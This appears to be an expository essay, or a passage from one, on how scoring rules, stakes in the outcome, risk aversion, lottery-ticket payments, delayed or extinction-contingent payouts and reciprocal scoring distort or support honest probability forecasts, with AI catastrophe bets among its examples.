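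Counting events over many questions doesn't solve the problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen falls between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A hundred forecasts of "1% to 3%" are calibrated if between one and three of the events happen, but a forecaster who always answers "0 to 100%" is calibrated whatever happens.

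Some forecasters can't say how plausible the different values in their range are, so they have no mean to report and need another way to choose. A forecaster might pick the report whose expected score is best in the worst case. If her range runs from one in a million to 1%, she would then report 1%, under the Brier score as well as the logarithmic one. For any report below 50%, she scores worse if the event happens, so her worst case is the highest probability in her range. With a range of 90% to 99%, she would report 90%, the less alarming end. This rule moves her report towards 50% to protect her score, regardless of how bad the event would be.

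Singh and colleagues prove that no rule can strictly reward an honest range if the honest answer has to do at least as well as every other answer for every probability in that range. Someone who honestly answers "0 to 100%" would have to do at least as well as someone who answers "exactly 2%", even if the chance is 2%. But someone who honestly answers "exactly 2%" would also have to do at least as well as someone who answers "0 to 100%", so the two must tie when the chance is 2%. Since the same holds for every other number, the rule has to give everybody the same score.

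In their solution, the person who will use the forecast pays the forecaster a share of what he gains from his decision, and tells her beforehand how he will turn her range into a choice. If he always uses the midpoint, she earns as much by answering "2%" as by answering "1% to 3%". So he picks the weight on the upper end at random after she has answered, and she knows only the odds of each weight. If every weight is possible, and each probability calls for a different action, reporting her honest range is her only best answer. She has to judge her own prospects by the user's weights, which is a lot to ask, but the arrangement lets the user decide how much caution to apply.

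*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) recommends the simpler practice of reporting one number and saying how easily it could change. A range can convey this. In the heart study, Spiegelhalter and colleagues treated a range of 30% to 40% as equivalent to having seen a symptom in 32 of 91 babies. They would give the next baby a 35.2% probability of the symptom and, if that baby had it, give the following baby 35.9%. A range of 34% to 36% would be equivalent to having seen more than 2,000 babies, so one new case would hardly change the probability.

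### When she has to round

Many people round a probability to show that they are unsure of it. Lewis objects that the error carries through later calculations, so if someone rounds 12% to 10%, everything he multiplies by it comes out a sixth too small. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

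The unequal penalties of the logarithmic score do matter when a form forces her to round, as in the earlier choice between 1% and 3%. Suppose the form accepts only whole percentages and her credence is 0.11%. Under the Brier score she should write 0, which is closer. Under the logarithmic score she should write 1%, because writing 0 risks an infinite loss. A reader would then see a number about nine times her credence, even though she followed her incentives.

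On a form that offers 1%, 10%, 20% and so on, 10% has a better expected score than 1% for any credence above about 4.0% under the logarithmic score, or above 5.5% under the Brier score. The effect reverses for likely events, so a forecaster with a credence of 95% who must choose between 90% and 99% should choose 90% under the logarithmic score and 99% under the Brier score. Organizers can remove most of the distortion by accepting more decimal places.

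### How weakly a score tests small probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about track records. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true chance. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that each must answer roughly a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that the better forecaster has the better score.

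The two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, the expected gap between their scores is around 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, the gap is about 0.0001 and 0.000001, respectively. Luck makes individual scores vary much more, with a variance of about 0.1. Its effect on an average falls only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting such small gaps takes an enormous number of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

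That is too strong, because much of the luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these have a true chance below 1%, so organizers who asked only about such events would need only about 1,000 questions. A cruder test needs even fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, her forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that.

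The incentive to report accurately is still weak for any single forecast. The expected Brier penalty depends only on the gap between report and credence, so overstating a 0.01% risk a hundredfold, as 1%, adds about 0.0001. Reporting 51% at a credence of 50% adds the same amount. The logarithmic score penalizes both errors more, adding 0.0095 for the hundredfold overstatement and 0.0002 for the change from 50% to 51%. In the thought experiment, a forecaster who replaced every chance below 1% with zero would have the same expected Brier score as one who replaced each with 1%.

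Organizers could find a thousand unlikely election results or storms to ask about, but not a thousand events like an AI catastrophe. Forecasters who do well on the questions organizers can ask may not do well on questions about such a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections is not a good reason to believe that prediction.

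## When the forecaster gains or loses by the event

A forecaster who answers a paid survey about an AI catastrophe may own shares that the catastrophe would make worthless. An extra dollar would matter more to her if the catastrophe happened, because she would have lost much of her money. This breaks the first condition for honest reporting, that a unit of score is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. Her best report is above her credence, because a higher report pays her more if the catastrophe happens and so works as insurance.

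### The best report for someone with a stake

In economics, a person's *utility* is the value she places on having a given amount of money, and her *marginal utility* is the value she places on one more dollar. We write v₁ for the forecaster's marginal utility if the event happens and v₀ if it doesn't.

Under any smooth proper rule, raising the report slightly moves money from one outcome to the other. The payment formulas given earlier for a convex curve G show the rate of exchange. A small increase in r raises the payment if the event happens in proportion to 1 − r, and lowers the payment if it doesn't in proportion to r. The forecaster weights each change by its probability and by what a dollar is worth to her in that outcome. At her best report the two changes balance:

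q(1 − r)v₁ = (1 − q)r·v₀, or

r/(1 − r) = (v₁/v₀) · q/(1 − q).

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive this condition for a forecaster whose income changes with the event. The ratio v₁/v₀ is again the odds multiplier k, but here it comes from her own finances, and the organizers may not know it.

Suppose she has *logarithmic utility*, which means that a dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much money. She has $100,000, and a catastrophe would leave her with $50,000. If the survey's payments are small compared with these sums, k is 2. Her credence of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, so her best report is odds of 2 to 49, or a probability of 3.9%.

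| Wealth if the event happens (100 if not) | k | Best report at a credence of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 16.9% |

If the survey pays $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, a forecaster who honestly reports 2% earns $3.96 after a catastrophe and $99.96 otherwise. If she reports 3.9% instead, she earns $7.69 or $99.85. The higher report acts as insurance, because she gives up 11 cents in the likely case to get an extra $3.73 in the unlikely one. At her credence of 2%, a fair price for that insurance would be about 8 cents, so she loses money on average. She accepts the loss because each dollar would be worth twice as much to her after the catastrophe, which makes the insurance worth about 15 cents to her.

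The first row of the table describes someone who would profit from the event. If she and the shareholder in the third row both have a credence of 2%, they report 1.0% and 3.9%, and a reader would think they disagree by a factor of about four.

However much she dreads the event, k depends only on how the event would change the value of a dollar to her. That value can change even when her wealth does not, which economists call *state-dependent* utility. She might need money for medicine after a disaster, which would raise k, or find that the shops had nothing to sell, which would lower it. If the event would leave nobody alive to spend the payment, k is zero.

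### Risk aversion without a stake

Scores paid in money can distort reports even if the event has no other effect on the forecaster's finances. At a credence of 2%, an honest report earns her far less if the event happens than if it doesn't. If she is *risk averse*, meaning an extra dollar is worth less to her the more she has, this difference puts her k above 1, and she should report more than 2%. At a credence of 98%, the difference is reversed, and she should report less than 98%. At 50%, both outcomes pay the same, so she should report 50%.

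This pull towards 50% grows with the size of the payments. Suppose the forecaster with logarithmic utility has wealth of 100 whether or not the event happens. If the quadratic rule above paid her up to 100, her best report would be 3.7% at a credence of 2% and 96.3% at a credence of 98%. If the rule paid her at most 1, her best report at a credence of 2% would be 2.02%.

In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. An investor pays him 100[1 − (r − y)²], where r is the probability he reports and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If he reports 75%, he gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which is 81.25 on average. If he reports 50%, he gets 75 whatever happens. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75.

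He can do better still with a report in between. Liu and Saona assume *exponential utility*, under which a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money he already has. Such an analyst, if he is just cautious enough to find the honest report and the certain 75 equally good, would do best by reporting about 63%, which pays 86 or 61. He is very cautious, since he would also turn down a coin toss on which he could lose 31, however much he could win. Such caution would be strange if the units were dollars, but less so if they were thousands of dollars.

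Armantier and Treich credit Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, in a 1970 paper on nonlinear utility and the probability score, with recognizing that proper rules can bias the reports of people who aren't neutral about risk. Early work usually considered one scoring rule and one form of utility. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove this bias for a wide class of rules that treat all outcomes alike. For a yes-or-no event, a risk-averse forecaster's best report lies strictly between 50% and her credence, unless her credence is 0, 50% or 100%, and greater risk aversion moves it closer to 50%.

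They also give an exact formula for the logarithmic score combined with exponential utility. If α measures risk aversion and b is the dollars paid per point of score, the odds of the best report equal the odds of the credence raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). When αb = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so a credence of 2% becomes a report of 12.5%. If the payments are a tenth as large, the best report is 2.8%.

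With three or more outcomes, risk aversion pulls the reported probabilities closer together, which can lead a reader to choose the worse of two options. Suppose a firm is comparing two projects, each of which can fail or can succeed in one of two equally valuable ways. For the first project, the forecaster thinks all three outcomes are equally likely, and she reports this honestly because the score pays her the same in each case. For the second, she gives failure a 32% chance, one kind of success a 68% chance, and the other no chance. The second project is slightly safer, but if αb = 1, she reports a 41% chance of failure for it, and the firm chooses the first. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such a reversal is possible under any rule in their class.

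Prediction markets can pull reports towards the previous forecast. In a market run by a scoring rule, each trader receives the score for her own forecast and pays the previous trader the score for his. Armantier and Treich point out that this gives her a stake in the event, because the amount she owes depends on what happens. She can avoid all risk by repeating the previous forecast, because what she receives then equals what she pays. A risk-averse trader who finds the market at 10% and believes 2% should therefore stop between the two.

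### When she can also bet on the event

A forecaster's report can become useless if she has a stake and buys insurance elsewhere, or if she has no stake and creates one by betting on the event.

Suppose she can buy or sell tickets at 5 cents each that pay $1 if the event happens. She has logarithmic utility, wealth of $100 and a credence of 2%, so she sells tickets. She stops when she would have $40 if the event happened and about $103 if it didn't. Her k is then about 2.6, and her best report in a survey with small payments is 5%. A second forecaster has the same utility function and wealth but a credence of 10%. He buys tickets until he would have $200 if the event happened and about $95 if it didn't. His k is then about 0.47, and his best report is also 5%.

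A risk-averse trader keeps buying or selling until her odds for the event, multiplied by v₁/v₀, equal the odds implied by the price. The same product gives the odds of her best report, so once she has traded as much as she wants at a price of 5 cents, she will report 5%. The organizers are then paying for a number they could have looked up. Armantier and Treich prove a version of this for a forecaster with a limited sum to bet, who over a range of credences adjusts her bet and leaves her report unchanged. Kadane and Winkler (1988) also found their most extreme distortions in an example of a market at equilibrium.

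### An experiment with dice in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in June 2009 with 301 people, mostly current university students, in the capital of Burkina Faso. Low salaries there let the researchers offer sums that mattered to participants. Each person considered 30 events determined by rolling two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 numbered pairs of payments. Each pair corresponded to a report under the quadratic rule, though the instructions didn't mention probabilities.

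A control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. A third imagined the larger payments but received a flat fee. Two more groups could earn the same payments as the control group, plus a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. The last two had 2,000 francs to bet on the event, at a return of two or four times the sum bet. Each group had between 41 and 48 people.

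The table gives the results for the simplest dice events. A group that reported honestly would have a slope of 1. The last column gives the value of Armantier and Treich's fitted formula for an event with a 90% chance.

| Group | Probability at which reports were accurate | Slope at that point | Fitted report for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48.0% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Tenfold payments | 50.1% | 0.29 | 67% |
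| Imaginary payments | 49.9% | 0.90 | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 | 42.5% | 0.62 | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 | 39.3% | 0.52 | 74% |
| Bet returning double | 49.3% | 0.54 | 78% |
| Bet returning fourfold | 40.2% | 0.50 | 73% |

Larger payments made the reports much worse. For an event with a 3% chance, the fitted report was about 10% in the control group and 33% in the group with tenfold payments. People with imaginary payments were the least biased, but they were also less consistent than the control group. In each set of ten simple events, they put neighbouring events in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 for the control group.

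People who are already better off if the event happens want the scoring rule to pay them if it doesn't, so the theory predicts that a bonus for the event will lower their reports. The bonuses did lower reports, but by less than predicted. In theory, reports should have been accurate at 25% with the smaller bonus and too low at every probability with the larger one. The betting groups also partly followed the theory. They bet more on likely events while lowering their reports, but they also placed some bets on very unlikely events, and their average bet was never the full amount.

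In the experiment, a personal loss raised the reported chance of a bad outcome, at least when that chance was 10%. This is relevant to rare disasters even though the stake was always a gain and had no visible effect on reports of the least likely events. A person who gets 8,000 francs if a 90% event happens is 8,000 francs worse off if it doesn't. The control group's reports implied a 16% chance of that unlucky outcome, and the reports of the group with 8,000 francs at stake implied 26%.

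Risk aversion probably doesn't account for all of the bias. Reports were further off when the chances were harder to work out, for example when people had to add the two dice. For those events the control group's slope fell from 0.74 to about 0.49, although the true chances and the payments were the same. Some people may have chosen numbers near the middle because they were unsure of the right one.

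### Smaller payments and adjusted payments

Smaller payments deal with plain risk aversion, as the report of 2.02% showed, but not with a stake in the event. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that if the payments are small enough, the curvature of the forecaster's utility can be ignored in practice. But the shareholder who would lose half her wealth has a k of 2 whether the payment is $100 or $1.

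Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, therefore require the forecaster's fortune, apart from the payments, to be independent of the event. Her fortune can still be uncertain. If she might lose her job, but is equally likely to lose it whether or not the event happens, a dollar is worth the same to her on average in both cases. An office worker meets this condition for afternoon rain, but a farmer may not. Hardly anyone meets it for an AI catastrophe, and an employee with shares in an AI company doesn't meet it for most questions about that company's models. The forecaster's need for money must also be independent of the event, since medical bills can raise k even if her savings are safe.

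Smaller payments may also fail to remove the bias from ordinary risk aversion if people consider the payment separately from the rest of their wealth. Suppose a forecaster has logarithmic utility for the survey payment alone. Under the quadratic rule used above, her best report at a credence of 2% is 9.8%, whether the maximum payment is a dollar or a million dollars, because only the ratio between the two possible payments matters to her. For people who judge payments separately, smaller sums reduce the bias only if their *relative risk aversion*, their reluctance to gamble a given fraction of the money, rises with the amount. Armantier and Treich's subjects behaved as if it did. If relative risk aversion instead falls as the amount rises over the relevant range, smaller payments can make the bias worse.

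Another remedy is to change the payments to suit the forecaster's utility, so that each point of score adds the same amount of utility. If the utility of a payment is its square root, the organizers can pay her in proportion to the square of her score, which makes her utility proportional to her score under the original proper rule. With scores between 0 and 1 and a top payment of 100, reporting a credence of 75% would earn about 88 if the event happens and 19 if it doesn't, instead of 93.75 and 43.75. Reporting 50% would now guarantee only 56. Liu and Saona work out the corresponding adjustment for exponential utility. When the forecaster has a stake in the event and the payments are small, the adjustment is simpler. If the organizers know that k is 2, they can pay half as much per point when the event happens, and the two factors cancel.

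All this requires the organizers to know a lot about her. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller warn that measurements of risk aversion are noisy and that it can change with a person's mood. If she has a stake in the event, the organizers would also need to know what she owns and how the event would affect it. Liu and Saona show that organizers who don't know how risk averse she is can learn little from her. The only rules that reward honesty at every level of risk aversion either ignore her report or, like the zero-one score, pay a fixed bonus when the outcome she called more likely occurs, apart from some special payments for people who claim to be certain. The organizers could instead settle for limiting misreports. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct a rule that keeps misreports within a fixed bound, provided risk aversion is below a known limit.

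Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest another approach, which they say finds the average credence if the group is large enough. It needs only the distribution of risk aversion in the population. The organizers take each report, work out which credence would have produced it at each level of risk aversion, and average the results. But the method seems to fail in a simple case. Suppose everyone believes 2%, half the group is almost neutral about risk, and the other half has αb = 1 under the logarithmic score. Half the reports are then 2% and half are 12.5%. Because the organizers don't know which half of the group each report came from, their calculation gives 4.1%. This is closer to 2% than the plain average of the reports, 7.25%, but still about twice what everyone believes.

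### Paying in lottery tickets

A cleverer remedy is to offer everyone the same prize and let the score determine the chance of winning it. Allen (1987) showed that with a scoring rule based on lottery tickets, the organizers don't need to know the expert's utility. The idea goes back to the statistician Cedric Smith, who imagined hiding a diamond in a large pile of beeswax and using the wax as currency.

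*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) introduced the version now common in economics experiments. The organizers draw a random number and pay the prize if the forecaster's error is smaller. If the error is (r − y)² and the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, her chance of winning is 1 − (r − y)². Since there are only two possible payments, a risk-averse person and a gambler both want the best chance of the larger one. Averaged over whether the event happens, that chance is highest when r equals q. The method can't use the logarithmic score without restricting the allowed reports, because that score has no lower limit and a probability of winning can't go below 0.

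Paying a forecaster in lottery tickets corrects for risk aversion but not for a stake in the event. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows that the odds of the best report are still k times the odds of the credence, where k is the utility gained by winning the prize if the event happens, divided by the utility gained by winning it if it doesn't. For the forecaster whose wealth would fall from 100 to 50, a prize of 10 gives k = ln(60/50)/ln(110/100), or about 1.9. Her best report at a credence of 2% is 3.8%, almost the same as when she was paid in money. Kadane and Winkler (1988) had reached a similar conclusion about another lottery-based method, which produced honest probabilities from people with curved utility only if they had no other stake in the event. Armantier and Treich note that the method would work if the stake were also paid in lottery tickets. An experimenter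 can arrange this in a laboratory, but not for a pension fund.

Someone who gives an event a 2% probability and values money twice as much if it happens will make the same choices among small bets as someone who gives it 3.9% and values money equally either way. Each choice depends only on the probability multiplied by the value of money, so no list of bets on the event can tell the two people apart, whatever the payments. Tsakas gives the example of the large gap between the chances that Democrats and Republicans give their own candidates. The two sides may have different beliefs, or each may be exaggerating because it cares who wins.

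### Do people respond to lottery tickets as they should?

Even without a stake in the event, people often fail to give the honest report that lottery-ticket payment is meant to produce. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students in Pittsburgh the chance, in tenths, that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one. They then asked the students to report that chance, with an $8 prize to be won under the rule just described. To answer honestly, the students only had to repeat the number they had been given.

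When the screen showed the chance of winning for each possible answer, many students gave false answers, which leaned towards 50%. When Danz and colleagues removed those figures, false answers were much less common and had no systematic lean. A third group started without the figures and learned about them gradually from feedback. These students gave few false answers at first but ended with as many as the fully informed group. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported that more than 40% of answers were false under full information and that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

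The payments may explain why. A student who knows the chance of red is 80%, and says so, has a 96% chance of winning if the result is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Answering 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, which can look like a good trade. Her overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. The temptation to misreport is greater for a rare event. If a forecaster believes the chance is 1%, reporting 11% instead raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't.

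Confusion seems to explain part of the result. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the lean towards 50%, although many answers were still false. But when another group saw only the pairs of winning chances, with no question about beliefs, most still didn't choose the best pair. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the lean towards 50%, but it reanalyses the original data, so it isn't an independent test.

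The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they hid the payment details, they found, as the original study had, that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain the gap. When they showed the details, the difference in confidence disappeared from the reports.

These problems don't make lottery tickets worse than the alternatives. Danz and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found them better than the ordinary quadratic rule, and that paying for accuracy under a proper rule has generally beaten not paying. But the post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which such methods, despite their theoretical advantages, didn't always produce better data than simply asking.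 Armantier and Treich think researchers who would accept more noise for less bias should consider unpaid questions. An organizer who does pay could leave out the table of chances and just tell forecasters that honesty gives them the best chance of winning.

### A test for the direction of the error

Tsakas's test can show only whether the report of a forecaster with a stake in the event is too high or too low, not what her exact credence is. The organizers must ask one further question and have some way to change the probability of the event slightly.

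For an AI catastrophe, this might be a donation to safety research, which would lower the probability. After the forecaster reports under a lottery-ticket rule, the organizers offer her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means she gets the prize and they make the donation, and tails means neither happens. In the second, heads means she gets the prize, and tails means they make the donation. Both tosses give a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of the donation, so her choice affects only whether the two happen together.

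If money would be worth more to her after a catastrophe, she would prefer to have the prize when the organizers haven't donated, because a catastrophe is then more likely. She picks the second toss, which shows that her report was above her credence. If she picks the first, her report was below her credence. If she is indifferent, she reported her credence. Her fear of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, since the chance of a donation is the same with both tosses.

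The organizers don't need to know how much the donation would change the probability, or anything about her finances. They should pay her for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that she doesn't adjust her report in anticipation of the second task. Tsakas adds that she must not care about the action for its own sake. Someone who disliked the charity, for instance, might prefer one toss for reasons unrelated to her report.

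For rare events, the preference the test relies on can be very weak. Suppose the forecaster whose wealth would fall from 100 to 50 thinks the donation would halve the risk, from 2% to 1%, and the prize is again 10. Choosing the right toss is then worth less than half a percent of the prize's value to her. Few donations could halve the risk of an AI catastrophe. The students in Pittsburgh often gave up a percentage point of their chance of winning, so many people might answer Tsakas's question almost at random. The test looks more practical for an event like a close election, where the organizers can change the probability noticeably and the forecaster has a large stake.

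## When the score cannot be collected if the event happens

A catastrophe that halves a forecaster's wealth makes each dollar from a survey worth more to her afterwards. Human extinction would make the money worth nothing, since she and everyone she could leave it to would be dead. Her odds multiplier is then zero, so reporting 0% maximizes the payment's expected value to her, however likely she thinks extinction is.

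Suppose a survey pays a forecaster $100 minus $100 times the Brier score for r, her reported probability of human extinction. She can spend the payment only if humanity survives, and in that case she gets $100(1 − r²), which is highest when r is zero. The logarithmic score has the same problem, because its infinite penalty for wrongly reporting zero applies only if humanity goes extinct, when she could not pay it.

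If the world survives, a forecaster who believes 2% earns $100 by reporting zero, only 4 cents more than the $99.96 she would earn by reporting her belief. If she believes 60%, reporting zero earns her $36 more. The most worried forecasters therefore gain the most by hiding their worry. A forecaster who writes 10% "to be on the safe side" is going against her financial incentive, which is to report zero.

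The distortion is smaller for disasters that most people would survive. If an event would kill a tenth of the world's population and she is as exposed as anyone else, k is about 0.9, and her best report at a credence of 2% is 1.8%. If the survivors would also be much poorer, k could rise above 1, in which case her best report would be above 2%. Organizers can correct for a known k by adjusting the payment, unless k is zero, in which case no payment is large enough.

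### Market prices on extinction

Traders in a prediction market have the same problem. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 is worth nothing to anyone who keeps it until then, even if she is almost sure of extinction.

The opposite ticket, which pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives, is no more informative. It has the same payoff as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same day, because both are worthless if humanity goes extinct. A trader should therefore pay the same price for either, whether they think the chance of extinction is 50% or 0.1%. At 50%, the trader may want to sell both and spend the money now, but that would lower both prices together. Dividing the ticket's price by the bond's will give a 100% chance of survival in either case.

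A trader might still pay a cent for an extinction ticket if she hopes to resell it for three cents when the public becomes more alarmed. The price would then depend on what traders expect other traders to pay, so a price of three cents wouldn't mean that anyone thinks the probability of extinction is 3%.

### Waiting until 2100

A distant deadline weakens the incentive a score provides, even if the event would not stop anyone from collecting it. At a real interest rate of 5%, a payment of $100 in 2100 is worth about $2.70 in 2026. The delay reduces the payment's value by the same proportion whether or not the event happens, so an honest report still has the highest expected value, but only by a very small amount. Someone who believes the probability is 2% but reports 10% lowers their expected payment by 64 cents in 2100, which is worth less than 2 cents today. Most adults who answer now will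 be dead by then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) gives slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

The delay can also bias the report if the organizers settle the question as soon as the event happens. Suppose a survivable catastrophe would happen in 2050 if it happened at all. The forecaster would be paid in 2050 if it happened and in 2100 if it didn't. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 2050 is worth 11.5 times as much as a dollar paid in 2100, so if her credence were 2%, her best report would be 19%. The organizers can prevent this by paying on the same date in both cases, or by adding interest to the later payment.

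### Bets paid in advance

A pessimist can profit from being right if she is paid before the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky and published the terms (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human aims has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

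Let p be the probability that the world ends in this way. Yudkowsky gets $100 now, and his expected repayment is $200(1 − p). If he values a dollar in 2030, in a surviving world, as much as a dollar in 2017, he breaks even when p is 50% and gains when p is higher.

Most people prefer to have money sooner, even when they are sure the world will survive. If Yudkowsky discounts later money at a real rate of d a year, he breaks even when

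1 − p = (1 + d)¹³/2.

The bet then attracts people with much lower probabilities. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030, less than four years away. The next table shows the probability above which a pessimist gains from each bet, with the second bet rounded to four years.

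| Yearly discount rate | Thirteen-year bet | Four-year bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Gains at any probability | 27% |

The shorter bet is a better test of belief because impatience has less time to affect the answer.

The option to borrow makes both bets harder to interpret. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and the bank, like Caplan, could not collect if the world ended. He should then prefer the loan even if he put p at 90%. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar objection in the comments on the 2017 bet, asking how it differed from any other loan and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended.

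Caplan's acceptance is also weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, extinction would have wiped out those savings too, so he only had to compare the bet with saving in a world that survives. He described the bet as primarily one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. By that reasoning, he could have accepted even if he believed there was a 40% chance of extinction, although he has made it clear that he thinks the danger is fanciful.

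The optimist also might not be repaid. A 20% chance of default would cut Caplan's expected repayment in a surviving world to $160, a real return of about 3.7% a year. He could ask for collateral, but that would defeat the purpose of the bet, because the pessimist would have to set aside $200 that he could have spent before the end in exchange for only $100. A participant in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which describes a larger bet of the same kind, raised this objection. He argued that someone who expects extinction and wants to fund a campaign against it would do better to donate the money directly than to lock up twice as much.

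Yudkowsky also wrote that he was trying to exploit Caplan's winning streak to keep the world from ending. Caplan had never lost a public bet, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the probability.

Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is some evidence against very high probabilities, but much weaker evidence against moderate ones. A 20% chance of extinction over 13 years is about 1.7% a year, so someone who believed it should be willing to pay roughly 1.7 percentage points more in interest. Few people would take on large debts for that, particularly if there were an 80% chance that the world would survive and they would have to repay them.

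### Paying people to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the event at all. It has three steps:

1. The organizers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into independent teams.
2. Each person predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, for example of the probability of human extinction by 2100.
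3. Once everyone has answered, the organizers pay each person more the closer she came to the other team's median.

They can pay her within days, and extinction in 2100 makes no difference to the amount. This solves the collection problem, but the payment now rewards her for predicting the other team's median instead of stating her credence. She should report her credence only if she expects the other team to reach the same number. If she believes 20% but expects their median to be 1%, she should report 1%.

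Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why they expect careful answers. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. They win a large prize only if all three answers match. Any of the three figures could then be an *equilibrium*, meaning that if all three give it, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the serious modelling, and believe that everyone who does it will get the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

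This argument is less convincing for the version that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, which compares each forecaster with a team's median. Anna alone can't move the median of a dozen people, however hard she works. If everyone else writes 0, both medians will be 0, and none of the others can earn more by switching to 500 million.

Their mathematical model supports honest reporting under stronger assumptions. Each forecaster wants her answer to be close to both the truth and the average answer, and she gets an independent, unbiased clue that is more precise if she works harder. She has no other information, so the clue is her best guess of both the truth and what others will say, and she reports it. A larger prize gives her more reason to work harder.

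A forecaster with information that nobody else has would do better to ignore it. To make this situation less likely, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. They also suggest recruiting people known to be well calibrated, so that nobody expects the others to be biased, and keeping team membership anonymous so that friends can't coordinate their answers.

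To test the method, they needed questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group knew its prizes would go to people drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which used five points from each person's range of forecasts, the matching group scored −0.51 and the accuracy group −0.61, a small but significant difference in favor of the accuracy group.

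The experiment is good evidence that predicting a skilled panel's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting the actual outcomes. But the panel's superforecasters were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, and no one can offer them such a prize for forecasting extinction. The questions were also about familiar quantities less than a month ahead, so participants could find recent data and reasonably expect the panel to use it.

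In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The forecasts converged, and the researchers judged that the resulting recommendations held up well in hindsight. The convergence alone would be weak evidence of accuracy, since the scoring rule rewarded agreement.

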